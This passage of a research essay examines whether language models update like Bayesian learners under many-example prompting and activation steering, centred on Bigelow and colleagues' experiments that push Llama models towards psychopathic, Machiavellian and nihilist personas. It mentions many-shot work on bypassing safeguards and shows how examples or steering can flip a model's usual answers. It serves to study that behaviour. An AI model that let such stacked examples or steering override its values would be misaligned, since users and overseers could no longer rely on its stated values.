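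The experimenter sees only the model's answers, which correspond to the last column. The share of ruthless answers levels off at 80% because a model that assigns 100% probability to a ruthless speaker still assigns a 20% probability to the other answer.

The calculation also assumes that the experimenter picked only typical answers. In a random sample, a fifth of the ruthless person's answers would be atypical, and each of those would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. On average, each answer would add 0.19 to the log-odds, so the odds would become even after about 24 examples instead of 10. Even an ideal learner would therefore update too fast on hand-picked examples, unless it knew that someone had picked them.

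### Fitting the curve to language models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this derivation into a formula that they could fit to data. With two hypotheses, the probability of the next answer is

(*ρ* × *p*^(*Kn*+1) + (1 − *ρ*) × *q*^(*Kn*+1)) / (*ρ* × *p*^(*Kn*) + (1 − *ρ*) × *q*^(*Kn*))

Here *ρ* is the prior probability of the persona, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an example with and without it. The efficiency *K* sets how much each example counts, because a model reads token by token and some examples are more informative than others. With *K* = 1 and the numbers above, the formula gives the last column of the table. With *K* = 0.5, the same rise takes twice as many examples.

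The researchers first tested this law on small models trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random processes, each with its own patterns, produced equal shares of the text. They then gave each trained model a series of short sequences from one process and measured the probability it assigned to the correct last symbol of each sequence. Models with only one or two layers did not learn from the context, so the averages cover only the deeper models.

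Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others. A power law has the form *Cn*⁻ᵃ plus a constant. The bounded power law and the logistic law also level off when there are few examples. An error of 0.03 below means that the curve typically misses the data by about 3% of the average probability. The parameter counts follow from their formulas for five processes.

| Law | Parameters | Error when fitted to all points | Error when predicting the rest from the first 5% |
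|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

All four laws describe the full curves about equally well, with the Bayesian law slightly the worst. It is the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but this may be due more to having few parameters than to Bayes' rule. To reduce the number of parameters, Arora and colleagues assumed that each process gives the same probability to text from any of the others. Without this assumption, the Bayesian law has 31 parameters. Its error on all points falls to 0.0269, but its prediction error rises to 0.1820, the worst of any law they tried. A version with 16 parameters and a different simplifying assumption had a prediction error of 0.0603, hardly better than the power law. Across all these versions, the laws with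 15 or 16 parameters also predicted better than those with 20.

The fitted parameters are better evidence for the law. The priors were roughly equal for the five processes, which matches the training text, and the efficiency rose when the examples were longer and so more informative. A power law has no prior to check against the training data.

Real models were harder to fit. On seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, the average error was 0.1599 for the logistic law, 0.1628 for the Bayesian law, 0.1637 for the bounded power law and 0.1675 for the power law. Most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues concluded that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but did not claim to have proved it, because other laws fitted equally well.

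### Does post-training change the prior or the learnability?

A Bayesian law can separate two effects of post-training. If post-training only makes the ruthless persona less probable at the start, the curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. If it damages the model's knowledge of how ruthless people answer, the curve becomes shallower and levels off lower. For instance, if *p* fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, the odds would become even after about 25 examples, and the share of ruthless answers would never pass 60%.

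Arora and colleagues fitted their law to the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which are the model before and after instruction tuning. Their evaluations included three personality questionnaires and a set of safety tests. The Instruct version had lower priors for the unwelcome behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior approached certainty in both versions. They concluded that post-training had lowered the prior probability of these behaviours without making them harder to learn from context.

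Their own small models show that this does not hold for all training. Further training on text from one favoured process mainly changed the prior at first, but more of it also made the models worse at predicting the other processes. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts lowered the probabilities for every process, even the favoured one.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) later tested the claim on larger models. It compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks where the examples have to override the model's expectations, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of ordinary capabilities, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24. On World Values Survey questions, with up to 21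 examples from the same person, instruction tuning lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.6% to 39.4%.

A change in the prior alone could explain these losses. A lower prior also reduces accuracy when there are few examples, and Sorensen and colleagues limited the context to 1,024 tokens and averaged over different numbers of examples. They list very strong priors among the possible explanations. To show a loss of learnability, they would have had to find that the instruction-tuned model's curve levels off at a lower accuracy.

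Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give stronger evidence in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can damage more than the prior. They trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models followed such instructions easily before the training, but after enough of it they mostly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. They also could no longer recognise which of two answers expressed the opposing value. In Bayesian terms, the training damaged the likelihoods, because a model that cannot tell which answers a collectivist would give cannot treat those answers as evidence of a collectivist speaker.

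However, the damage was easy to repair. A short round of training on recognition questions raised both recognition and instruction-following in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its trained default. Part of this recovery may have occurred because the two kinds of question are worded similarly. Dierking and colleagues also steered the models with instructions instead of examples, and trained them on one side of a single value, which is much narrower than ordinary post-training.

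Theory also gives a reason to expect a lower ceiling. Many developers train a model to earn a reward while penalising it for moving away from its original answers. Dierking and colleagues set out the ideal result of this training, in which the odds between two answers are multiplied by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward. If the ruthless answer's reward is lower by the same amount in every context, training might divide its odds by ten however many examples come before it. The ceiling would then fall from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 29% (0.4 to 1), and more examples could not raise it.

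The ceiling could be lower even when the posterior is near certainty, because in Arora and colleagues' law the ceiling depends on *p*. The Instruct version of Llama generally learned better from examples than the Base version did, but not on the safety tests, where a lower ceiling remains possible.

### Bayesian learners that follow a power law

A 2024 paper by Anil and colleagues on bypassing models' safeguards introduced power laws to the study of many-example prompting. An error that follows a power law falls as *n*⁻ᵃ, where *n* is the number of examples, so doubling *n* always divides the error by the same factor, which is 2 when *a* = 1. When an error falls exponentially, each additional example divides it by the same factor. With two fixed hypotheses, the predicted fall is exponential. In the ruthless example, the remaining gap to 80% eventually shrinks by 37.5% with each new example.

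A power law may therefore look like evidence against Bayesian updating, but it counts only against a Bayesian with a short list of hypotheses. A learner who doesn't know how often a speaker says "Yes" might begin by treating every rate *r* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of *n* "Yes" answers in a row is then *r*ⁿ for each rate. Bayes' rule weights the rates by this probability, and the chance of another "Yes" is their weighted average:

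∫ *r*ⁿ⁺¹ d*r* / ∫ *r*ⁿ d*r* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession. If the speaker in fact always says "Yes", the learner's error is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 10% after 8 examples, 5% after 18 and 1% after 98. By comparison, a learner who gave even odds to "always Yes" and "Yes half the time" would have an error of about 0.2% after 8 examples. Laplace's learner improves more slowly because many rates just below 1 remain plausible after a run of "Yes" answers, and each further answer rules out only a few of them.

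The same thing happens with several unknown quantities. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) give the error of an exact Bayesian learning the *d* coefficients of a linear rule from noisy examples. With almost no prior knowledge and a noise variance of 1, the squared error after *t* examples is *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1). For five coefficients, this is 0.5 after 16 examples and 0.05 after 106. As *t* grows, the error approaches a power law with an exponent of 1.

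A Bayesian model can also allow for diminishing returns directly. Bigelow and colleagues do this by letting the log of the likelihood ratio grow as *N*^(1−*α*) for *N* examples. Because modelers can choose both the hypotheses and how much to discount additional examples, Bayesian models can fit many curves, so a good fit is only weak support for a Bayesian account.

### Power laws that come from averaging

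Experimenters usually plot an average over many questions, and an average can have a shape that none of the individual curves has. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on models that attempt a maths problem many times and succeed if any attempt is correct. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. Across 128 maths problems, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average over the problems followed a power law.

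They proved that the explanation lies in the hardest problems. The error of the average (strictly, the negative logarithm of the average success rate) falls as *k* to the power −*b* if the density of problems with very small *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). Under mild assumptions the converse also holds. In the simplest case, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average failure rate is

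∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

This is almost the same as the error in Laplace's rule, because both calculations average exponentials over a spread of rates. Laplace's learner averages over the rates it considers possible, while Schaeffer and colleagues average over the problems in a test. The model's attempts are independent, so it learns nothing from one to the next, but the average still follows a power law.

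A model with two fixed hypotheses could produce a power law in the same way. Its answers might approach the persona's quickly on some questions and slowly on others, depending on how informative the examples were about each question. The average gap would then shrink more gradually than any exponential. Arora and colleagues, whose laws also describe average behaviour, built 50 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. Plotting each question separately would help, if the experimenter repeats each one with enough different sets of examples to reduce the noise.

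In studies of people, too, averaging can hide the shape of individual curves. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance, reports that Heathcote and colleagues examined learning data from 475 people. An exponential fitted better than a power law in more than 80% of individual cases, but a power law fitted the averaged data better. In the balance study's own data on forgetting, the power law's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the two curves fitted almost equally well when the researchers pooled all the measurements. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves from cognitive tasks and found that several power laws joined end to end described individuals better than a single one. They disagree with Heathcote and colleagues about the shape of the individual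 curve, but they also warn that a smooth average may hide it.

Variety in what there is to learn can also produce a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a learner that is a simple lookup table. It masters each situation the first time it occurs and can't generalise to any other. With 20 equally common situations, the chance that the next one is new falls by 5% with each example, which is an exponential. If the same learner instead faces situations that range from common to very rare, with the *k*th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², the chance falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. The learner then needs four times as many examples to halve its error.

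Novikov concludes that an observed curve can't reveal the learner's internal structure. In a similar model, *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) finds that almost any distribution over infinitely many items gives some sort of power law, but mostly one close to 1/*n*, which is faster than most experiments show. The exponent of an observed curve could therefore rule out some distributions, but it would not identify the mechanism, because Novikov obtains the same exponents from differences between learners, between situations or within the calculation that adjusts a network's weights.

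### Power laws that come from copying

Attention is the part of a language model that lets earlier tokens affect its prediction of the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, attention components that copy patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts early experiments on small models in which removing induction heads reduced how much predictions improved between the 50th token and the 500th. This suggests that copying contributes to the improvement in small models, although larger ones may also rely on other mechanisms.

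Because attention weights add up to 1, simple copying can produce a power law. Suppose every matching example gets the same weight and the rest of the context gets as much weight as ten examples. After *n* examples, the rest gets 10/(10 + *n*) of the total weight, which is 50% after 10 examples, 10% after 90 and 1% after 990. If the model mixes copied answers with its default answer in these proportions, the default's influence eventually falls as 1/*n*.

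If the rest of the context counts as much as two examples, and the copier answers "Yes" half the time by default, it follows Laplace's rule exactly.

Anil and colleagues tried to derive power laws from attention. Arora and colleagues object that this derivation predicts a pure power law, which does not level off when there are few examples, whereas curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out copying in general. In the version above, the default keeps most of its weight for the first few examples, so the curve levels off at both ends.

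Real attention can also give more weight to examples that resemble the question. This makes it a form of kernel regression, which predicts an answer by averaging earlier answers and counting the most similar cases most heavily. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed language models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy. If the answers vary smoothly with the questions, the best achievable error falls as a power law in the number of examples. Novikov gives the exponent as 2*s*/(2*s* + *d*), where *s* measures smoothness and *d* is the number of features in which the questions differ. With *s* = 2 and *d* = 4 the exponent is one half, so well-tuned copying could in principle produce slow curves as well as fast ones.

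A copier of this kind responds to the content of the questions, so sensitivity to content isn't enough to show that a model is inferring a persona. A better test would use examples that are equally similar to the final question but differ in how well they distinguish ruthless people from others. Only a Bayesian learner should respond to that difference.

### Comparing a model with an exact calculation

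An experimenter can avoid fitting a flexible curve by choosing a task with a known prior, where Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Nguyen and colleagues did this with linear rules. They gave models a description of a rule and stated how precise the description was and how likely it was to concern the right rule. They then measured how many examples the description was worth.

Suppose an ideal learner is estimating five coefficients. A fully reliable description that gives each one to within about 0.1 is worth about 106 examples at the start. If there is a 10% chance the description is of a different rule, it is worth only 4.7. A reliable but much vaguer description is also worth 4.7 at the start, so we can't tell the two apart from the learner's first answers. After 100 examples, the precise but doubtful description is worth a further 83.5 examples, because the data have usually shown by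 then whether it applies, while the vague one is worth only 0.45.

When language models answered without reasoning first, all of them used very precise descriptions much less than an ideal learner would. With reasoning enabled, most closely matched the ideal learner's error. These were numerical tasks, and models may handle values differently, but the result suggests that how Bayesian a model appears can depend on whether it reasons before it answers. Arora et al. and Bigelow et al. both measured next-token probabilities directly, so the models in their studies could not reason first.

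## Experiments with many examples of a persona's values

Researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer for a linear rule with known noise, but not how confident a model should be, after 20 worked examples, that a nihilist is speaking. Bigelow and colleagues instead fitted an equation to models' answers and asked whether its parts behaved like a prior and evidence. They also moved the same answers by changing the models' internal activations directly. They posted the work in November 2025, revised it in March 2026 and published it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In a summary for general readers, they compare examples to accumulating evidence, and changes to the activations to a nudge to the model's prior tendency.

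### The experiment

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The statements came from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Three of the five main sets describe psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The other two concern moral nihilism, the view that nothing is really right or wrong, and the belief that life has no meaning. These two are the closest to stated values in the ordinary sense because they express a view about what matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a set with the same name as the one about life having no meaning, and describes that set's persona as someone who sees all endeavours as ultimately pointless.

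In each trial, the context was a conversation in which a user asked about a series of statements and the assistant answered "Yes" or "No" as the persona would. For example, the user might ask whether "Nothing we do matters in the end" is something the model would say, and the assistant would reply "Yes". After up to 128 such exchanges, the user asked about a new statement, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer. They tested 25 different numbers of examples, including zero, and averaged the results over 100 randomly drawn sequences for each.

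The examples appear in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier answers, and they contain no argument that life is meaningless. So if the Bayesian account is right here, the belief that changes is about who is speaking.

The second intervention was activation steering. Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The researchers ran the model on questions followed by the persona's answers, and on the same questions followed by the opposite answers. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the second average from the first to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations pushes the model's answers towards the persona's, and subtracting it pushes them away. Half of the persona's answers are "No", so a vector that only made the model say "Yes" more often would not have produced this effect. Steering worked well in only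 one or a few of the model's layers, and the main experiments with Llama used layer 12.

### The equation

Bigelow and colleagues describe the persona's log-odds with four fitted numbers:

log-odds = *a* × *m* + *b* + *γ* × *N*^(1−*α*)

To convert log-odds into a probability, use

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−log-odds))

(One equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the persona less probable with every example, but the final model agrees with the version here.)

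The number *b* is the log-odds of the persona with no examples and no steering, so it is the prior. The equation assumes that the persona always gives the matching answer and any other speaker always gives the opposite one, so the probability of the matching answer equals the probability of the persona. In practice, *b* is therefore the log-odds that the model gives the matching answer by default. The curve starts at the prior and approaches 100%, whereas the two-hypothesis learner in the previous section gave ruthless answers half the time at the start and never more than 80% of the time.

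*N* is the number of examples and *γ* sets how much they count. The researchers derived this term from a rule used in work on how people learn concepts, in which a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-probability for every answer it fails to predict. The persona predicts all the examples and the competing hypothesis predicts none, so the evidence grows in proportion to *N* before the exponent discounts it. If *α* = 0, every example counts in full, and the larger *α* is, the less each new example adds.

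The remaining term, *a* × *m*, represents steering. The researchers multiply the steering vector by a strength *m* before adding it to the model's activations, and *a* converts that strength into log-odds. They justify the term with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. If the log-odds of a concept depend on how far the activations extend in its direction, adding *m* copies of the vector changes the log-odds by the same amount for any input, so the researchers call this a change in the prior.

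### A worked example

Suppose *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, so the evidence from *N* examples is the square root of *N*. With a prior of 1%, *b* = −4.6, and the persona's probability reaches 50% when the square root of *N* is 4.6, after about 21 examples. With a prior of 0.1%, *b* = −6.9, and this takes about 48 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds, prior 1% | Probability | Log-odds, prior 0.1% | Probability |
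|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 4 | −2.6 | 7% | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 9 | −1.6 | 17% | −3.9 | 2% |
| 16 | −0.6 | 35% | −2.9 | 5% |
| 25 | 0.4 | 60% | −1.9 | 13% |
| 36 | 1.4 | 80% | −0.9 | 29% |
| 49 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.1 | 52% |
| 64 | 3.4 | 97% | 1.1 | 75% |

The first example adds 1 to the log-odds, the second adds 0.41 and the twenty-first adds only 0.11. Lowering a persona's prior probability therefore delays the crossing more than it would without the discount. If every example added 1, the two crossings would come after 4.6 and 6.9 examples, and each further tenfold cut in the prior would delay the crossing by another 2.3 examples. With the discount, the first tenfold cut delays the crossing by 27 examples and the next delays it by another 37.

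Now suppose that *a* = 2.3 and the researchers steer towards nihilism with strength 1. This adds 2.3 to the log-odds, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase in the prior odds, so a model that started at 0.1% follows the 1% curve instead. After 36 examples, the probability of a nihilist answer would be 80% instead of 29%. Near the crossing, a modest change in steering can reverse the usual answer, although with no examples the same steering would only raise the probability from 0.1% to 1%. Bigelow and colleagues point out that such sudden changes matter for safety.

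### How well the equation fits

The measured curves were S-shaped when plotted against *N*^(1−*α*), and steering moved them sideways as the equation predicts. Steering towards the persona shifted the curve left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering away shifted it right. With the number of examples fixed, the probability of the persona's answer also followed an S-shaped curve as steering grew stronger. This held for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilism sets and between −3 and 3 on the other three. Beyond a certain strength, which differed between sets, the model's behaviour broke down and the probability drifted to 50%, even after many examples.

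On data left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five sets. For the number of examples needed to make the persona 50% likely, it was 0.97. Other models gave similar results.

| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five main sets | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
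| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | |
| Traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | |

These are high correlations for an equation with four free numbers, which the researchers fitted to 725 averages for each model and set. But the test was easier than "held-out" may suggest. The researchers left out groups of two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing ones. Except at the two ends, the missing strengths lay between ones used in the fit. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, had tested their scaling law by predicting late examples from early ones. The researchers also fitted the numbers separately for every persona. Many of the measured values lie on the long plateau near 100%, where any equation that puts the rise in the right place will do well.

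Bigelow and colleagues looked for persona sets on which the model would start low and come close to 100% within 128 examples, so the S-shape doesn't show that a model would adopt every outlook given enough of them. On traits with a higher prior, the probability sometimes rose more steeply or levelled off earlier.

The averaging also limits what the results show. The researchers report that their equation fits averages better than it fits the raw data, and they compare this with crowds of people whose average judgement is close to optimal although the individuals' judgements are not. A smooth average can hide abrupt changes. If the answer to each question flipped from the Assistant's to the nihilist's at its own threshold, somewhere between 5 and 60 examples, the average would still form an S-shaped curve. The equation would then describe how the thresholds are spread over the questions, and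 the model would never have had intermediate confidence in any single answer.

### Why later examples count for less

Under Bayes' rule, each independent and equally informative example raises the log-odds by the same amount, so there should be no discount (*α* = 0). Bigelow and colleagues added one because, in earlier experiments, models' predictions had improved as a power law in the number of examples. They fitted *α* to the data.

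They took the form of the discount from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, where *N* counted training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. A network can memorise the urns it saw in training and infer which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the proportions from the draws alone. They predicted which method would dominate at each stage of training by weighing how well each one fits the data against its complexity. They included the discount because networks learn more slowly as training goes on, and they treated this slowness as a constraint under which the learner performs as well as it can. In their view, researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is.

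That is a reasonable way to study a limited learner, but it makes a good fit weaker evidence that stated values shift the way beliefs do. If the discount can take whatever value best fits the data, Bayes' rule no longer predicts how fast the answers should change.

The derivation's final equation is also inconsistent with its starting assumption. The derivation assumes that the model's error falls as *N*^(−*α*), so with *α* = 0.5 the error should halve between 100 and 400 examples. But in the final equation, with the numbers from the worked example, the probability of a non-nihilist answer falls from about 0.5% to about 0.00002% over that range. The equation can still describe the data well up to 128 examples, but *α* then only adjusts the shape of the curve and has no clear meaning.

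Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that the examples aren't independent. If someone has said that life has no purpose, we already expect them to say that existence is meaningless, so the second answer should count for less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan et al., 2026) interprets *α* this way, as diminishing returns from correlated observations. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond et al., 2024) suggests something similar for statements from the same collection. In its tests, the answers of more advanced models levelled off after fewer statements, perhaps because the models inferred what the user wanted from the first few and the rest were redundant.

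Redundancy would justify some discount, though not necessarily this one. If *N* measurements all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, they carry as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.1, ten measurements are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 9.2, and no number of them is equivalent to more than ten. In the equation, by contrast, the evidence grows without limit. An experimenter could test the reply by comparing examples that nearly repeat one another with examples chosen to be as varied as possible. If *α* measures redundancy, it should be close to zero for the varied examples.

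Some evidence suggests that models discount examples even when none of them is redundant. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models records of coin tosses, which are independent by design. After a record of 64 tosses, they added 16 more on the same line. An ideal observer's prediction would move by about a fifth of any change in the new tosses' share of heads, but Llama-3.1-8B's prediction didn't move at all. When the same 16 tosses came on a new line, the 64 old ones together counted only as much as about 17 new ones. So how much each toss counted depended on the layout of the text. Coin tosses aren't values, but Bigelow and colleagues got their main results with the same model, and its discounting of persona examples may also have little to do with redundancy.

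### Does steering change a prior?

Steering shifts the curve sideways, as a different prior would, but so would anything that added a fixed amount to one answer's score. This is because the log-odds are the difference between the scores of "Yes" and "No". *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which steering adds to each word's score an amount proportional to the steering strength. In that model, gradually raising one answer's score relative to the other's produces an S-shaped curve, whether or not the scores represent beliefs.

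Narcissism doesn't fit the separation of prior and evidence well. In Llama-3.1-8B, it needed more examples than the other four personas, and weak steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its examples carry a weaker signal. That would explain why it needed more of them, but not why steering affected it less, because a prior doesn't depend on how informative the examples are. Weak examples could reduce the effect of steering if the steering vector, which comes from the same kind of statements and answers, captures how the model represents the evidence.

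Steering also seems to act like a prior only while it continues. Li and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between coin-toss records with 75% and 25% heads and added it once, at the end of a record. The model's prediction changed as much as if it had read a different record. The model then read 16 new tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the change survived, while a real difference between records kept 42% of its effect. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 24% and 43%. The change remained when the model instead read a neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, so it was the new evidence that removed it.

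When Li and colleagues instead added the vector at every position, it behaved like the constant in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, and new tosses didn't remove it. A Bayesian's prior also remains in the log-odds as a constant, but here the constant remained because the software kept adding it. When the vector was added once, the two smaller models did not retain its effect as they retained that of a real record. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with a different architecture, kept 40% of the effect of a single addition and 29% of the effect of a real record. Other models may not respond to steering at all, as Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct.

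The equation also has only one scale, which runs from the persona to everything else, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only binary concepts. A model that starts to answer like a nihilist might be imitating a depressed person, a provocative philosophy student or someone who contradicts whatever the Assistant would normally say. The contrarian would match the nihilist on every statement in the test. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also affected its representation of anger, so an intervention aimed at one concept can easily affect others. To find out which character the model has adopted, a researcher would have to ask questions that nihilists, depressed people and contrarians would answer differently.

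### The same curve from preferences

Economists and psychologists often describe choices with the same equation and no evidence at all. Suppose that a person values two options at *U*₁ and *U*₂ and usually picks the better one, but sometimes picks the other, more often when they are close. A standard model of noisy choice gives the probability of the first option as

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*U*₁ − *U*₂)/*T*))

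Here *T* is a temperature that measures the noise. When *T* is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the option she values more, and when it is very high, she picks almost at random. The log-odds of her picking the first option are the difference in value divided by the temperature, (*U*₁ − *U*₂)/*T*.

To turn Bigelow and colleagues' equation into a model of changing preferences, let *U*₁ be the value of giving the nihilist's answer and *U*₂ the value of giving the other one, and suppose that

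*U*₁ − *U*₂ = *T* × (*a* × *m* + *b* + *γ* × *N*^(1−*α*))

With *T* = 1 and the numbers from the worked example, a model that starts at 1% favours the ordinary answer by 4.6 units. Each example makes the nihilist's answer a little more attractive, so the model is indifferent after 21 examples and favours the nihilist's answer by 2.4 units after 49. Steering adds a fixed amount to that answer's attractiveness. Doubling both the temperature and the difference in value would leave every probability unchanged, so the data don't determine the size of the units either.

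Both readings use the same equation with different names for its terms, so they give the same probability for every number of examples and every strength of steering. They would have the same 0.98 correlation with the measurements and predict the same crossings, and a better fit on more data couldn't favor one over the other. The discount is slightly easier to accept under the preference reading, because no rule of rational choice requires each example to change a preference by the same amount.

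Bigelow and colleagues' results rule out a model that needs a fixed number of examples before switching, whatever the steering. They also rule out one in which steering only changes the noise, because a change in temperature would pull the answers towards 50% or push them away from it but couldn't move the point at which the two answers are equally likely. So examples and steering seem to change a quantity that adds up in log-odds. The results leave open whether that quantity is confidence in a persona, the appeal of an answer or simply a score.

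### Experiments that could separate the readings

The two readings predict different results when an experimenter changes the odds of a persona without making its answers more attractive, or the reverse. One way to do this is to vary a stated base rate. The experimenter could tell the model that the answers in its context all come from one respondent, drawn at random from a group in which 1 person in 100 is a nihilist, and then ask it to predict the respondent's next answer. In another version, half of the group would be nihilists. For a Bayesian, the change from 1 in 100 to half raises the log-odds that the respondent is a nihilist by 4.6, however many examples are in the context. If the model has instead acquired a preference from reading the answers, there is no reason to expect that preference to change by the same amount, or at all.

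Payoffs should have the opposite effect, changing the model's own answer but not its prediction of what the respondent said earlier. Suppose the experimenter promises to give money to a hospital whenever the model answers "No". On the preference reading, the log-odds of "No" should increase by the extra value divided by the temperature. The prediction should stay the same, because a donation now can't change what the respondent already said. The experimenter would have to ask for the prediction and the model's own answer separately. If the examples change the prediction but not the model's own answer, they have changed a belief about the speaker but not the stated value.

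An uninformative context is a useful control for both experiments. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much a statement in the context disturbs answers to factual questions. A false statement lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the statement was the answer the model had given without any context. Repeating that answer adds no new information about the question, so this part of the effect can't be an ordinary update on evidence. Without such a control, researchers running a persona experiment may count some of the same disturbance as learning.

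Li and colleagues recommend following every induced belief with new evidence, because two states that produce the same answer now can respond differently later. To test values this way, an experimenter could bring a model to a 60% probability of nihilist answers, using examples in one conversation and steering in another, and then add ten answers from someone who finds life full of purpose to both. Under Bayesian updating, the log-odds should shift equally in both conversations if steering only changed the prior, apart from any discount that depends on the number of earlier examples. This would test whether the two interventions produce the same state, but it wouldn't by itself show that the state is a belief, since an acquired preference might also respond to opposite examples.

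### Larger models and other tasks

Bigelow and colleagues' own test on Llama-3.1-70B is the closest thing to a replication on a larger model. The equation fitted just as well, but the model began to match the personas after only a few examples. If that also holds for other large models, most of the curve will lie within the first few examples, which may give too few data points to show its shape. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) similarly reports that, in the Gemma 3 family, internal representations changed little over a conversation in the 4-billion-weight model but more in larger models.

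The 2024 benchmark by Miehling and colleagues used the same collection of persona statements but presented them as instructions. The prompt listed one or more statements as principles the model abides by, and the researchers then asked yes-or-no questions about other statements. On a scale where 1 is the distance between the two extremes, a single statement moved Llama-3.1-8B an average of 0.39 towards the ethical and philosophical outlooks but only 0.16 towards political ones. The effect generally grew with more statements and then levelled off, much as it does with examples. Following instructions can thus produce a similar curve, although a Bayesian could treat the statements as evidence of what the user wants. In some models, adding statements sometimes reduced the effect, which the equation can't reproduce because an additional matching example always raises the log-odds.

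Kowalyshyn and colleagues reused the equation on a task that didn't involve values. They arranged 16 nouns in a ring or a square grid, gave Llama-3.1-8B (without instruction tuning) long walks in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours, and tested whether it could name a valid next word. They proposed that the more complex arrangement should have a lower prior. The grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, and the model did need a longer walk to learn the grid. Linking the prior to complexity goes further than fitting *b* freely, but with only two arrangements, any lower prior for the grid would look like a penalty for complexity, whatever its cause. Testing the proposal properly would require a third arrangement.

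Kowalyshyn and colleagues also examined the model's activations and found that, when walks on the ring and the grid were mixed together, separate parts of the activations represented each. When they inserted activations from a grid context into a ring context, the model favoured neighbours in the grid, even for links that had never occurred in the ring context. Simple copying of earlier steps can't explain this. But for those links the effect was weaker or appeared only in later layers, so copying evidently contributed too. They conclude that inference and copying operate side by side, and that the choice between believing and copying may be a false one.

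Li and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 397 billion weights, the largest in these follow-ups. An ideal observer would treat a record of 64 coin tosses and a summary of the same counts as equally strong evidence. Across the nine models, the record was worth between 20 and 53 new tosses and the summary between 9 and 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the larger models reasoned in writing before answering, they added up the counts, and both forms of evidence were worth between 58 and 67 tosses. If Bigelow and colleagues' models had been able to reason first, they might have weighed a nihilist's answers quite differently, and they might also have detected that someone had filled the conversation with those answers.

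## When facts about the speaker change the values expressed

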